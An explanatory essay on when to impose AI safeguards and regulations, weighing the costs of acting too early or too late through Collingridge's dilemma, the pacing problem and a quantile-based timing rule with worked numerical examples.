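# The costs of acting too early and too late on AI risk, and how they set the timing of safeguards and regulation

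## The decision and its two errors

AI developers and governments restrict AI models to prevent harm, and they must decide when each restriction starts. Choosing the date is hard because models gain abilities at a pace nobody can predict exactly, and many restrictions are worthwhile only once a model can do something dangerous. A restriction that starts years before the danger costs money and delays useful products without protecting anyone. One that starts after the danger arrives leaves people exposed until it takes effect. The planner who picks the date may be a company's safety team, a regulator or a legislature.

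A *threshold* is a level of AI capability at which a specified serious harm becomes possible without further safeguards. One example is the ability to break into a company's computer network, without human help, while the company's security staff are defending it. The *crossing date* is the unknown date on which a model first reaches the threshold. A *measure* is any restriction whose timing the planner is choosing. It can be a developer's own safeguard, such as letting only vetted security professionals use a model's hacking skills, or a legal rule, such as a ban on releasing a model before a government body has tested it.

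A measure that takes effect before the crossing date is an *early error*, and one that takes effect after it is a *late error*. The *burden* is the drawbacks of the measure while it is in force, including compliance work, delayed benefits and lost competition. In the network example, an early error means that honest researchers lose a tool for finding and repairing weaknesses at a time when no attacker could have used it to break in. A late error means that anyone with access to the model can use it to break in for weeks or months before the measure takes effect. The burden continues after the crossing date, but from then on there is also harm for the measure to prevent. Both errors vary in size, so a measure that is a week early should not be treated like one that is ten years early.

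### Reading a forecast of the crossing date

A probability forecast gives, for each date, the chance that the crossing will have happened by then. Write T for the crossing date and F(t) for the probability that T falls on or before date t. F never goes down as t moves later, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. A *quantile* is the same information looked up in the other direction: the planner starts with a probability and finds the date. The 10 percent quantile is the date with a 10 percent chance of crossing by then, and the median is the 50 percent quantile. Suppose that a planner in January 2027 holds this invented forecast:

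| Date | Chance of crossing by then |
|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 10% |
| End of December 2027 | 25% |
| End of December 2028 | 50% |
| End of December 2030 | 70% |
| Ever | 80% |

The forecaster's median date for the crossing is the end of 2028, so the crossing is as likely to come before then as after. The forecaster also sees one chance in four that it comes in 2027. A measure that takes effect at the end of June 2027 has a 10 percent chance of being late, while one that takes effect at the median has a 50 percent chance. Which date is better depends on the cost ratio, which forecasts do not include. This ratio compares the cost of a month of early error with the cost of a month of late error.

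The remaining 20 percent of the probability is on "never". Progress in hacking skill could stall, or defenders could use the same models to strengthen their networks as fast as attackers improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that whether a new capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders depends on practical barriers as well as technical potential. (The report is from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction.) Because the curve levels off at 80 percent, this forecast has no 90 percent quantile. If no model ever crosses, a measure remains in early error, and its costs are wasted, for as long as it stays in force.

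The median also depends on whether it covers the whole forecast or assumes that the crossing happens at some point. In the example, assuming that the crossing happens moves the median to the date when F reaches 40 percent, half of 80. If the probability for 2028 is spread evenly over the year, that date is in early August 2028, almost five months sooner.

A forecast changes as time passes, even without other news. Suppose the planner is sure at the end of 2028 that no model has crossed. The original forecast put half of its probability on a crossing by then, so the planner has to remove that half and rescale the rest. The chance of a crossing by a later date t, given none by date s, is (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)). The chance of a crossing by the end of 2030 is now (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 40 percent. The chance that no model ever crosses has doubled from 20 to 40 percent.

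Real forecasts are less tidy, partly because forecasters disagree about what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before, so a median can quickly become outdated. A threshold defined by one testable harm, as in the network example, leaves less room for this kind of confusion, though it doesn't make the date easier to predict.

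### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry about acting too early or too late is older than the debate over AI. Its best-known statement comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions tend to hold at different times, a problem Collingridge called the dilemma of control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the argument to AI, quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time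 consuming".

His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but the car had become very hard to change. Part of the reason is that other technologies grow up around a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. People also acquire an interest in keeping things as they are, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses in its account of the dilemma. This tendency of a practice to become harder to change with time is called *entrenchment*. Rules can become entrenched in the same way, so the dilemma does not by itself favour early regulation.

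Collingridge thought that the dilemma completely undermined the use of forecasts. He held that people make decisions about new technologies in ignorance, without usable probabilities, and should therefore prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists further remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. It criticizes later writers for citing the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his thinking.

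Croy found a gap in Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions easy to correct. Ease of correction costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. That requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thought that foresight comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. This seems right. A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed is useful when planners already know which harm to worry about and are unsure only of its timing. For harms that nobody has thought of yet, there is no threshold to forecast, so Collingridge's advice to stay correctable has more force.

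The historical record also suggests that the dilemma is real but manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control went well in several kinds of case, including new technologies that did harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. It also went well for nuclear power and civil aviation. Engineers could not fully analyse the rare disasters in advance, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. Control was harder for technologies with vague boundaries, where one name covers many unlike activities, and the article includes artificial intelligence among them. Still, a particular AI threshold may not be a hard case even if AI as a whole is. Breaking into a network, for example, is a familiar harm, even if using an AI model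 to do it is new.

### The pacing problem

A second idea from the study of technology is what Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents evidence that computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. One of Marchant's examples is an American air-quality statute. Congress tied its requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for changes to that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

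*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) attributes much of the slowness of rulemaking in the United States to procedure. Agencies have to complete layers of analysis and prepare for lawsuits before issuing a rule. By the time a rule against one form of digital deception takes effect, the deception may have changed.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would still not know what to put in it, and a planner who knew the crossing date exactly would still be late if the law took longer to pass than the time remaining.

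Suppose a statute needs 18 months from first draft to taking effect, and work starts in January 2027. Under the invented forecast, again assuming an even spread within the year, the chance that a model has already crossed by the time the statute takes effect in mid-2028 is about 37 percent. No choice of start date can bring the chance of late error below that figure. For a developer that can switch on a safeguard within three months, the chance of late error is about 5 percent.

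People who accept the pacing problem draw opposite conclusions from it. In the introduction to the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, Andrew Askland argues that lawyers should follow a technology from its early stages, because design choices become locked in. Dickinson thinks lawmakers should stop trying to keep up with technology. In Dickinson's view, the general law of negligence, fraud and contract already covers most new harms, courts can adapt it case by case, and innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes injury. This approach accepts late error as normal. That is reasonable where victims can sue and the defendant can pay for the damage, but much less reasonable for harms too large for anyone to compensate, which are the harms for which people usually propose thresholds.

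### Three questions about timing

Arguments over whether to "regulate AI now" often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- When should a government or company build the ability to act, for instance by hiring people who can test models or by obtaining the legal power to demand information?
- When should it impose a measure?
- How strict should the measure be?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock advise governments to build institutional capacity at once but hold back heavy restrictions until the need is clear. They assume that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. Their approach preserves what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. They say it would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, with the cost falling on taxpayers. That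 is plausible for some of their proposals, since a government that hires its own evaluators costs a developer little. But they also propose reporting requirements and some mandatory testing, which would burden companies, though far less than a ban would.

Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass laws now that take effect only when a trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a set score on a test, and that gradually become stricter as models grow more powerful. Access to specialised medical-research models, for example, could narrow in steps, with non-experts losing it first. Legislators would finish the slow work of lawmaking before the crossing date, so the 18 months in the example above would no longer delay the response. The approach depends heavily on the trigger, however, and Sarma and colleagues warn that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that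 people dispute their significance when models reach them.

The strictness of a measure affects how much is lost by imposing it too early or too late. A rule that developers must keep logs of suspicious requests wastes little if it comes two years early, but it also prevents little harm. A ban on release could prevent a great deal of harm, but would waste a lot if imposed two years too soon. A planner can therefore introduce a light measure early and schedule a strict one for later.

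People on both sides of the debate call the costs of the two errors "asymmetric", which means they are unequal but doesn't specify which is larger. In a RAND publication, Sarma and colleagues argue that for security measures, the cost of being unprepared substantially exceeds the cost of building testing capacity too soon. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes premature regulation as worse than continued study. Part of this disagreement arises because RAND is comparing the costs for the ability to test models, while Lawfare is discussing binding rules. Both could be correct, because acting too early may do less damage than acting too late when the measure is a testing laboratory, but more when it is a ban, even if the threshold is the same.

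## Choosing a start date from a forecast

A forecast of the crossing date and a cost ratio are together enough to fix a start date. Let c be the cost of a month of early error and d the cost of a month of late error, and assume for now that neither changes with the length of the error. The expected cost is the average over all possible crossing dates, with each date counted in proportion to its probability. It is lowest at the date t where

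F(t) = c / (c + d)

F(t) is the chance that a model has crossed the threshold by date t. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the right-hand side is 1/10, so the measure should take effect at the 10 percent quantile. If the two are equally bad, it should take effect at the median. Under the invented forecast for January 2027, the measure should take effect at the end of June 2027 if being late is nine times as bad, and at the end of December if it is three times as bad.

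### Deriving the rule

Suppose the planner has tentatively chosen date t and is considering waiting one more month. If a model has already crossed, which has probability F(t), waiting adds a month of late error, a loss of d. Otherwise, waiting avoids a month of early error and saves c. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as c × (1 − F(t)) is larger than d × F(t). This holds at early dates, when F(t) is close to zero. As t moves later, the expected saving falls and the expected loss rises until they are equal, at F(t) = c/(c + d).

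The same result follows from calculus. The expected cost of starting at t is c × E[max(T − t, 0)] + d × E[max(t − T, 0)], where E is the expected value. Its slope is −c(1 − F(t)) + dF(t). The slope never decreases as t moves later, so the expected cost is lowest at the date when the slope reaches zero.

Inventory theorists call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Each unsold copy wastes its purchase price, and each missing copy loses a sale. Kellogg School of Management's *Notes 3 Random variables* derives the best order by comparing the added cost and benefit of one more copy, just as the planner does for one more month. The start date corresponds to the size of the order and the crossing date to the demand, so starting too late is like ordering too many papers. Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888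 to work out how much cash a bank should hold, and the modern treatment goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951). In experiments, people who face the newsvendor's choice tend to order too close to the average demand. A planner with the same habit would pick a date too near the middle of the forecast.

The value of d must account for the burden, which continues after the crossing. If b is the monthly burden and h is the harm that the measure would prevent in each month after the crossing, a month of early error imposes a burden of b. A month of late error allows harm h but spares everyone the burden, so d is h − b. The rule then becomes F(t) = b/h, which means the planner should start when the monthly harm, multiplied by the chance that a model has already crossed, equals the monthly burden. A ratio of 1 to 9 therefore describes a measure that prevents harm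 ten times as large as its burden. If h is smaller than b, the measure is not worth having even after the crossing.

### An example with a median of 36 months

Suppose that a forecaster puts the median crossing date 36 months from now and describes the uncertainty with a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of the waiting time then follows a bell curve, so the crossing is as likely to come before month 18 (half the median) as after month 72 (twice the median). The log standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve, is 0.8 here, so the forecaster sees about a two-thirds chance that the crossing falls between month 16 and month 80.

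The table shows the best start date for several cost ratios. The last column shows each date's expected cost in burden-months when the true ratio is 1 to 9. One burden-month is the cost of starting one month too early.

| Cost of a late month, in burden-months | Best quantile | Start date | Expected cost if a late month really costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Month 36 | 89 |
| 3 | 25% | Month 21 | 46 |
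| 9 | 10% | Month 13 | 40 |
| 19 | 5% | Month 10 | 41 |
| 99 | 1% | Month 6 | 44 |

Starting today would impose 50 burden-months, because the average wait is about 50 months. (The average exceeds the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.) So at this ratio, starting today is much better than starting at the median, though neither is best.

A planner who starts on the best date, month 13, can still expect an average of 37 months of early error, along with about 11 days of late error. Starting at the median cuts the early error to 21 months but raises the late error to seven and a half months. Each month of late error counts as nine burden-months, so the late error at the median comes to about 67 burden-months. Because late error counts so heavily, a good plan usually starts well before the crossing, and critics may be right that a well-timed rule has been in force for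 years without preventing anything.

A narrower forecast allows a later start. With a log standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the median stays at month 36, but the 10 percent quantile moves from month 13 to about month 22, and the lowest achievable cost falls from 40 to 21 burden-months. In this example, uncertainty about the crossing date is a reason to start sooner, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to wait. A wider forecast makes early crossings more likely, and each month of starting too late costs more than each month of starting too early. If a measure instead costs more for each month it starts too early, its best start date is after the median, and a wider forecast makes that date later still.

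*The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) studies the same trade-off for a traveller who must decide when to leave without knowing how long the trip will take. The chance of being late that minimises the traveller's expected cost depends only on the cost per minute of being early and of being late. If the distribution of travel times keeps its shape while its spread changes, the lowest achievable expected cost of being early or late is proportional to the standard deviation. The lognormal curve in the 36-month example changes shape as it widens, so this proportionality is only approximate, but the cost still roughly doubles.

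### A deliberately biased forecast

A planner who expects the crossing around month 36 can be rational to prepare for month 13. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best single number to act on is biased away from the worse error. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, that number is the mean plus z times the standard deviation, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with probability c/(c + d) below it. At a c-to-d ratio of 1 to 9, z is −1.28.

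In the example, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the formula applies directly to the logarithm. The logarithm of the start date is the logarithm of 36 minus 1.28 × 0.8, which puts the start date at 36 percent of the median, or month 13. With the narrower forecast, it is 60 percent of the median, or month 22. When costs grow evenly, as Christoffersen and Diebold note, the start date for a forecast of any shape is the date when its cumulative probability reaches c/(c + d).

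The best safety margin depends on how uncertain the forecast is, so the margin should change when the uncertainty does. Christoffersen and Diebold compare the best forecast with one that always uses the margin suited to average uncertainty. When uncertainty is very low, the fixed margin can do worse than no margin. In the 36-month example, a planner who chose a 23-month margin under the wide forecast and kept it after the forecast narrowed would incur 26 burden-months instead of 21.

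Weather forecasters tend to predict more rain than falls, a "wet bias" that Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014) discuss in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*. The bias may reflect unequal costs, since an unexpected downpour ruins a picnic while an unexpected dry day annoys few people. It causes problems when someone mistakes the biased number for an honest estimate. Sarma and colleagues advise that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. That is reasonable for choosing a planning date, but if a planner reports that date as the forecast, others may add their own safety margin to it. It is better to publish the forecast and the cost ratio separately.

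### One forecast, several start dates

The cost ratio depends on the measure as well as the threshold, so one start date is unlikely to suit every restriction. The table applies the 36-month forecast to three measures against a model that can break into company networks. The costs are invented and in arbitrary units, and each row adds a measure to those above it.

| Measure | Monthly burden | Further harm prevented per month after crossing | Start when F(t) reaches | Start date |
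|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of suspicious requests | 1 | 20 | 5% | Month 10 |
| Limit hacking skills to vetted users | 10 | 100 | 10% | Month 13 |
| Ban release | 30 | 60 | 50% | Month 36 |

A planner with these numbers would require logs in month 10 and vetting in month 13, but would wait until month 36 for the ban, because logs and vetting already prevent most of the harm that the ban would prevent. If the ban would prevent all 180 units on its own, a planner who compared it with doing nothing would divide 30 by 180 and start it around month 17, which is 19 months earlier than if the other measures were counted. Arguments for a strict rule often compare it with no rule at all, which tends to make it look more urgent than it is.

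Two people who share a forecast can also disagree about the start date for a measure. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against innovation differently. More forecasting research won't settle such a dispute, because it is about c and d.

### When lateness causes one fixed loss

Some losses do not grow with each month of delay. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters people need to run it, no later rule can recall the copies. For that model, a ban on publication is as useless a week after the release as it is a year after.

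Suppose that a crossing before the measure takes effect causes a one-time loss L, and that the measure does no good after such a crossing. While no model has crossed, waiting another month saves c but risks L. The chance of losing L is the hazard, which is the chance of a crossing in the next month given that none has happened yet. The planner should therefore start when the hazard rises to c/L. In symbols, the hazard is f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where f(t) is the slope of F at date t.

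In the 36-month example, the hazard starts near zero and reaches 1 percent a month between months 7 and 8. It passes 2 percent around month 14, peaks at 2.8 percent around month 36 and slowly declines, since a long period without a crossing suggests that the threshold may be far away. The best start is between months 7 and 8 if L equals 100 burden-months, and month 14 if L equals 50. If L is below about 40, the planner does better with no measure, because the burden of guarding against the loss is likely to exceed the loss. The rule works only while the hazard is rising, so the planner still has to compare the date it gives with never starting.

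Many harms combine a fixed loss, L, with a continuing one, d. A stolen customer database, for instance, stays stolen, while further break-ins add to the damage each month. The planner then starts when c(1 − F(t)) equals dF(t) + Lf(t). *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) includes both kinds of cost for commuters, who may lose pay for being late at all and more for each further minute. It finds that commuters leave earlier as travel times become more uncertain, some so much earlier that their chance of being late falls. If the longest possible delay is known and the fixed penalty is large enough, commuters allow for that delay and are never late. A planner cannot do this for an AI threshold, because the earliest possible crossing date may be tomorrow, so the nearest equivalent is to start at once.

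### No crossing, discounting and lead times

The rule needs little change if the threshold may never be crossed. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that no model ever crosses it and applies the lognormal forecast to the other 80 percent. F(t) then rises more slowly and levels off at 80 percent. The start moves from month 13 to month 14 at a ratio of 1 to 9, and from month 21 to month 24 at 1 to 3. If no model ever crosses, the total burden has no upper limit, but each month of waiting still saves c, so the planner can still compare one month with the next. If early months cost more than four times as much as late ones, c/(c + d) is above 80 percent and F(t) never reaches it, so the planner should not schedule the measure at all.

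Discounting gives less weight to burdens and harms that lie further in the future. If the planner discounts both kinds of error at the same rate, the best date does not change, because the derivation compares a burden and a harm in the same month and any discount reduces both equally. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result that the same quantile remains best however the planner stretches or compresses the time scale on which errors count, as long as the dates stay in order.

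Discounting matters when the harm comes much later than the burden. If the damage from each month of lateness comes five years afterwards, a discount rate of 5 percent a year reduces d from 9 to about 7 and moves the start from month 13 to month 14. Discounting also limits the total burden of a measure that is never needed, because at 5 percent a year a permanent burden has a present value of 240 burden-months.

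The formula gives the date when the measure should take effect, so the planner must subtract the time needed to prepare it. Work on a safeguard that takes three months to build and should be working in month 13 must start in month 10. Work on a statute that takes 18 months should have started five months ago. If legislators begin today, the statute takes effect in month 18, when the chance that a model has already crossed the threshold is 19 percent instead of 10. The expected cost rises only from 40 to about 43 burden-months, because costs change slowly near the best date. Missing that date by a few months is therefore a poor reason to give up on the statute.

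So far the planner has known how long preparation takes and has been unsure only of the deadline. Preparation time is often uncertain too, like the trip length for Fosgerau and Karlström's commuter, who has a known deadline. When both are uncertain, the planner should forecast the crossing date minus the preparation time and start work at the c/(c + d) quantile of that difference. Subtracting the average preparation time instead would usually start the work too late when being late is worse than being early, because it ignores the chance that an early crossing coincides with a slow legislature.

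### Where the formula breaks down

Nobody knows c and d precisely, and the damage from a wrong guess depends on whether it is too high or too low. In the 36-month example, suppose a late month really counts as 9 burden-months. A planner who believes it counts as 99 starts in month 6 and loses 4 burden-months compared with the best plan, while a planner who believes it counts as 1 loses 49. Overestimates can do more damage in other cases. If early and late months are really equally bad, the total is 37 burden-months for a start in month 13, compared with 29 for a start at the median.

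A planner who is unsure about d should use its average, provided that the uncertainty about d is unrelated to the crossing date. This gives high values a lot of influence. Suppose a late month is equally likely to cost 3 or 99 burden-months. The average is 51, which puts the start in month 7, close to the date for 99 and far from month 21, the date for 3. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that arguments from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precaution if someone points to a large enough catastrophe. This can happen with the formula, since a large enough d always leads to an immediate start. The planner can at least state d openly and estimate c just as carefully, including less visible parts such as research that nobody pursued because of the rule.

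At extreme ratios, the start date also depends on the tail of the forecast, which is the part forecasters know least about. Widening the log standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the 1 percent quantile from month 14 to month 6, and there is rarely enough evidence to say which width is right. *Profit Estimation Error in the Newsvendor Model Under a Parametric Demand Distribution* (Siegel and Wagner, 2021) studies a newsvendor who estimates the demand distribution from a sample of past demand. The newsvendor tends to overestimate the profit from the best order, by about 3 percent in one of the paper's examples. With lognormal demand the order is slightly wrong as well, though correcting it adds almost nothing to profit. The paper's correction for the inflated profit relies on repeated observations of demand. A planner has no record of past crossings of the same threshold, so the 40 burden-months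 in the example may be too optimistic by an unknown amount.

Past decisions give some indication of the costs people have in mind. Guler and colleagues work backwards from forecasts to the cost ratios that would make them optimal. They find that the US Federal Reserve treats overestimates of economic growth as about 1.5 times as costly as underestimates, and that a computer manufacturer treats underestimates of sales as about four times as costly as overestimates. Similarly, a planner who accepts the 36-month forecast and schedules a measure for month 36 is acting as if each month early costs as much as each month late. This shows the planner's priorities, or the pressure the planner is under, but not the true costs.

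*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where AI is closely connected to other systems, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action add up steadily.

 

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* concludes that delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action when failures spread from one system to another. Suppose the monthly cost of being late in the 36-month example doubles with every three months of lateness. If that cost starts at 9 burden-months, the best start date moves only from month 13 to month 10, because a planner who starts that early is rarely late by much. If it starts at 1, the best date moves from month 36 to month 17. Planners who think acting too early and acting too late are about equally costly therefore gain the most from finding out whether delay costs multiply.

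Uneven growth can also favour a later start. If both costs grow with the square of the error, the best date is what Gneiting and other statisticians call an expectile, which depends on the size of the errors as well as their likelihood. At a ratio of 1 to 9, it falls around month 25, a year later than the quantile rule gives. The forecast has a long tail of late crossings, so an early start could prove far too early, and squaring gives such large errors much more weight. Burdens might grow this way if a rule becomes entrenched and drives more and more research abroad. The planner therefore needs some evidence about how each cost grows, as well as its size in the first month.

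A deeper problem with the formula is that the measure itself can change the crossing date. A limit on the computing power used for training could delay the crossing, while announcing a future ban could bring it forward if developers hurry to release models before the ban begins. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related case, in which safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe but uses the same computing power that advances AI. In that model, the planner's choices affect the risk, so no fixed forecast can describe it.

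Applied mechanically, the quantile rule would even count a successful delay against the measure. If a limit postpones the crossing by a year, the rule treats the extra year as a year of early error, although the limit produced it and may have prevented a year of harm. The planner has to go back to comparing total burden and total harm across possible start dates, using a separate forecast for each date. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, which estimate how the expected dates would change under different policies. They point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

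## What acting too early costs

The calculations so far treat the burden as a steady monthly amount that stops when the measure does. That is true of some burdens, such as the wages of staff who write reports for a regulator, but others continue after the planner lifts the measure. An industry that stopped building for ten years has lost ten years of practice, and the firms that closed in the meantime do not reopen.

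This difference affects the best start date. A recurring burden counts in full against each month of starting sooner. A one-off burden hardly affects the date, because the planner bears it no matter when the measure starts. A burden that outlasts the measure makes an early month more harmful than it looks at the time. The examples below use the 36-month forecast again, with a measure that imposes a burden of 1 a month and prevents harm of 10 a month after the crossing. With no other burdens, its best start is month 13.

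### Compliance work

Rinehart estimated that complying with a single AI reporting rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or about 28 weeks of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, that would be $171,000, which is 17 percent of revenue for a start-up with $1 million in sales and about 0.02 percent for a company with $1 billion.

Companies rarely face only one rule. In 2025, all 50 states introduced AI bills and legislators adopted or enacted roughly 100 measures, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI*. When states' rules differ, a company can apply the strictest ones to every product or sell different versions in different states. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economist Patrick McLaughlin compares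 this problem to the many tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Adding up the hours for each rule can still overstate the total, since one safety report may satisfy several states.

A developer writes its procedures and builds its logging system once, then pays a smaller amount to run them. Suppose that setting up the measure costs 12 burden-months. Waiting a month only delays this cost, which saves a month's interest, or 0.05 burden-months at 5 percent a year. The best time to start is still month 13. The set-up cost matters more in deciding whether to have the measure at all, and the money is wasted if no model ever crosses the threshold or if legislators rewrite the rule before it is needed.

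### Delayed benefits

How long a measure delays useful products depends partly on whether companies need permission first. Carmakers in the United States can sell a new design without prior approval from the Department of Transportation, which enforces its safety rules afterwards through recalls and fines. Aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval in advance, which can take more than a decade, according to an article by Maxwell Tabarrok quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If AI regulation comes too early, requiring advance approval for models would therefore delay useful products more than relying on penalties would, even if the safety standard is the same.

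Before 1947, an American state could veto an interstate gas pipeline on its territory. The same blog reports Liscow, Shapiro and Williams's finding that the miles of gas pipeline built each year rose nearly sixfold after Congress ended the veto. Oil pipelines still needed each state's approval, and their construction held steady. A general building boom is therefore an unlikely explanation, though demand for gas may have grown faster than demand for oil for unrelated reasons. Builders already knew how to lay pipes, so construction could pick up once the veto was gone.

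Recovery is harder when an industry learns by building. Alex Tabarrok's *No Doing, No Learning* (2026) gives the example of nuclear power. Construction costs for early American demonstration reactors fell by 81 percent between 1954 and 1968, but for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, costs rose by 187 percent. A court decision in 1971 and the reaction to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then pushed costs up faster and slowed construction further. A 2017 paper by Peter Lang, which Tabarrok cites, estimates that if the earlier trends had continued, nuclear power would have cost about a tenth as much by 2015, and the extra electricity could have prevented up to 9.5 million premature deaths.

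Lang's figure assumes that early progress would have continued for almost half a century, but new technologies often improve quickly at first and then slow down. The cost figures also don't separate the effect of regulation from other reasons why reactors became more expensive. Tabarrok replies that the number is staggering even if quartered, which would leave about 2.4 million deaths. The estimate is better evidence that the lost benefits could be very large than of how large they were.

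A temporary restriction can do much more harm if it stops developers from learning as well as selling. Suppose a technology is worth 1 unit a year at first, and experience raises this evenly to 10 units a year over a decade, after which it stays there. If a one-year restriction blocks sales while developers go on learning, society loses about 1.5 units. If it also stops the learning, every later improvement arrives a year late. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the loss is then about 8 units, most of it long after the restriction ends. Counting only the benefits missed during that year would capture less than a fifth of this loss.

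The calculation assumes that nobody else keeps learning. With AI, developers in other countries probably would keep learning, and a safeguard that limits one of a model's skills to vetted users doesn't prevent most of the learning. A ban on developing more capable models is much closer to the nuclear case.

### Weaker competition

Compliance costs that are trivial for a large company can keep a small one out of the market. Dickinson describes a pattern in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experiments. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* lists European data privacy rules among the laws that have held back investment, in this case venture capital. Repealing such a rule lets new firms enter but does not bring back those that investors declined to fund.

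The effect also tends to grow with time. Marginal Revolution summarises the political scientist Marver Bernstein's 1955 theory that a regulator passes through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. The agency is created after a scandal, and its first staff are reformers willing to confront the industry. The public then loses interest, while the industry keeps lobbying, hires former regulators and supplies much of the agency's information. By old age, the agency protects the companies it was meant to control. The standard example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to regulate railways but eventually shielded them from competition by lorries.

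On this theory, starting a measure six months too early does little harm to competition, but starting it ten years too early may do a great deal. This favours a later start than the quantile rule gives, as do costs that grow with the square of the error.

Losing some competition could have a compensating benefit. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI providers that sell the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders. In his model, when liability for harm is too low, strong competition encourages individual providers to remove their guardrails, even though society would be better off if all of them kept theirs. Having fewer rivals could weaken that incentive. But a rule requiring every provider to keep guardrails would address the problem directly, so the possible benefit is a poor reason to accept a rule that drives small firms out.

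### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

A rule written early may target a danger that turns out to be minor and miss the one that matters. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) argues that an American AI law passed in 2024 would have been badly out of date by March 2026. In 2024, few people outside the field worried about agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, but two years later agents were the main concern.

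Kristian Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, proposes asking where a risk arises and whether the rule acts at that point. Those questions are hard to answer for a general technology. In an earlier Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen opposed requiring developers to prove their AI models harmless to get a license, arguing that nobody can predict all the models' uses and that users are to blame for some harms. Defining what a rule covers is also difficult. A Marginal Revolution post about proposals to prohibit AI agents notes that even OpenAI's older o3 model could open museum websites to check which exhibitions were on. A ban broad enough to cover every agent might also cover this use.

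Craig Pirrong (2026) argues in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that regulators tend to write rules that cover too much or too little because they know less than developers about what AI models can do. Following the legal economist Steven Shavell, Pirrong shares Dickinson's preference for making companies pay for harm afterwards, since they can then use their own knowledge to choose precautions. Shavell, too, recognises that this works poorly when a company could not pay for all the damage.

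A measure that targets the wrong danger produces both errors at once, since companies bear its burden while the real danger remains uncontrolled. If the measure has probability q of targeting the right danger, the harm it is expected to prevent falls from h to qh, so under the timing rule the planner should start it when F(t) reaches b/(qh). If q is 50 percent, the example measure should start when F(t) reaches 20 percent, in month 18 instead of month 13. If q is 10 percent, its expected benefit never exceeds its burden, and the planner should not schedule it.

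Repealing a badly aimed rule ends its burden, but a replacement may take years to pass. A planner can reduce this risk by writing the rule to cover the harm, such as unauthorised access to a network, without specifying the technique that seems most likely to cause it.

### The postponed EU AI Act

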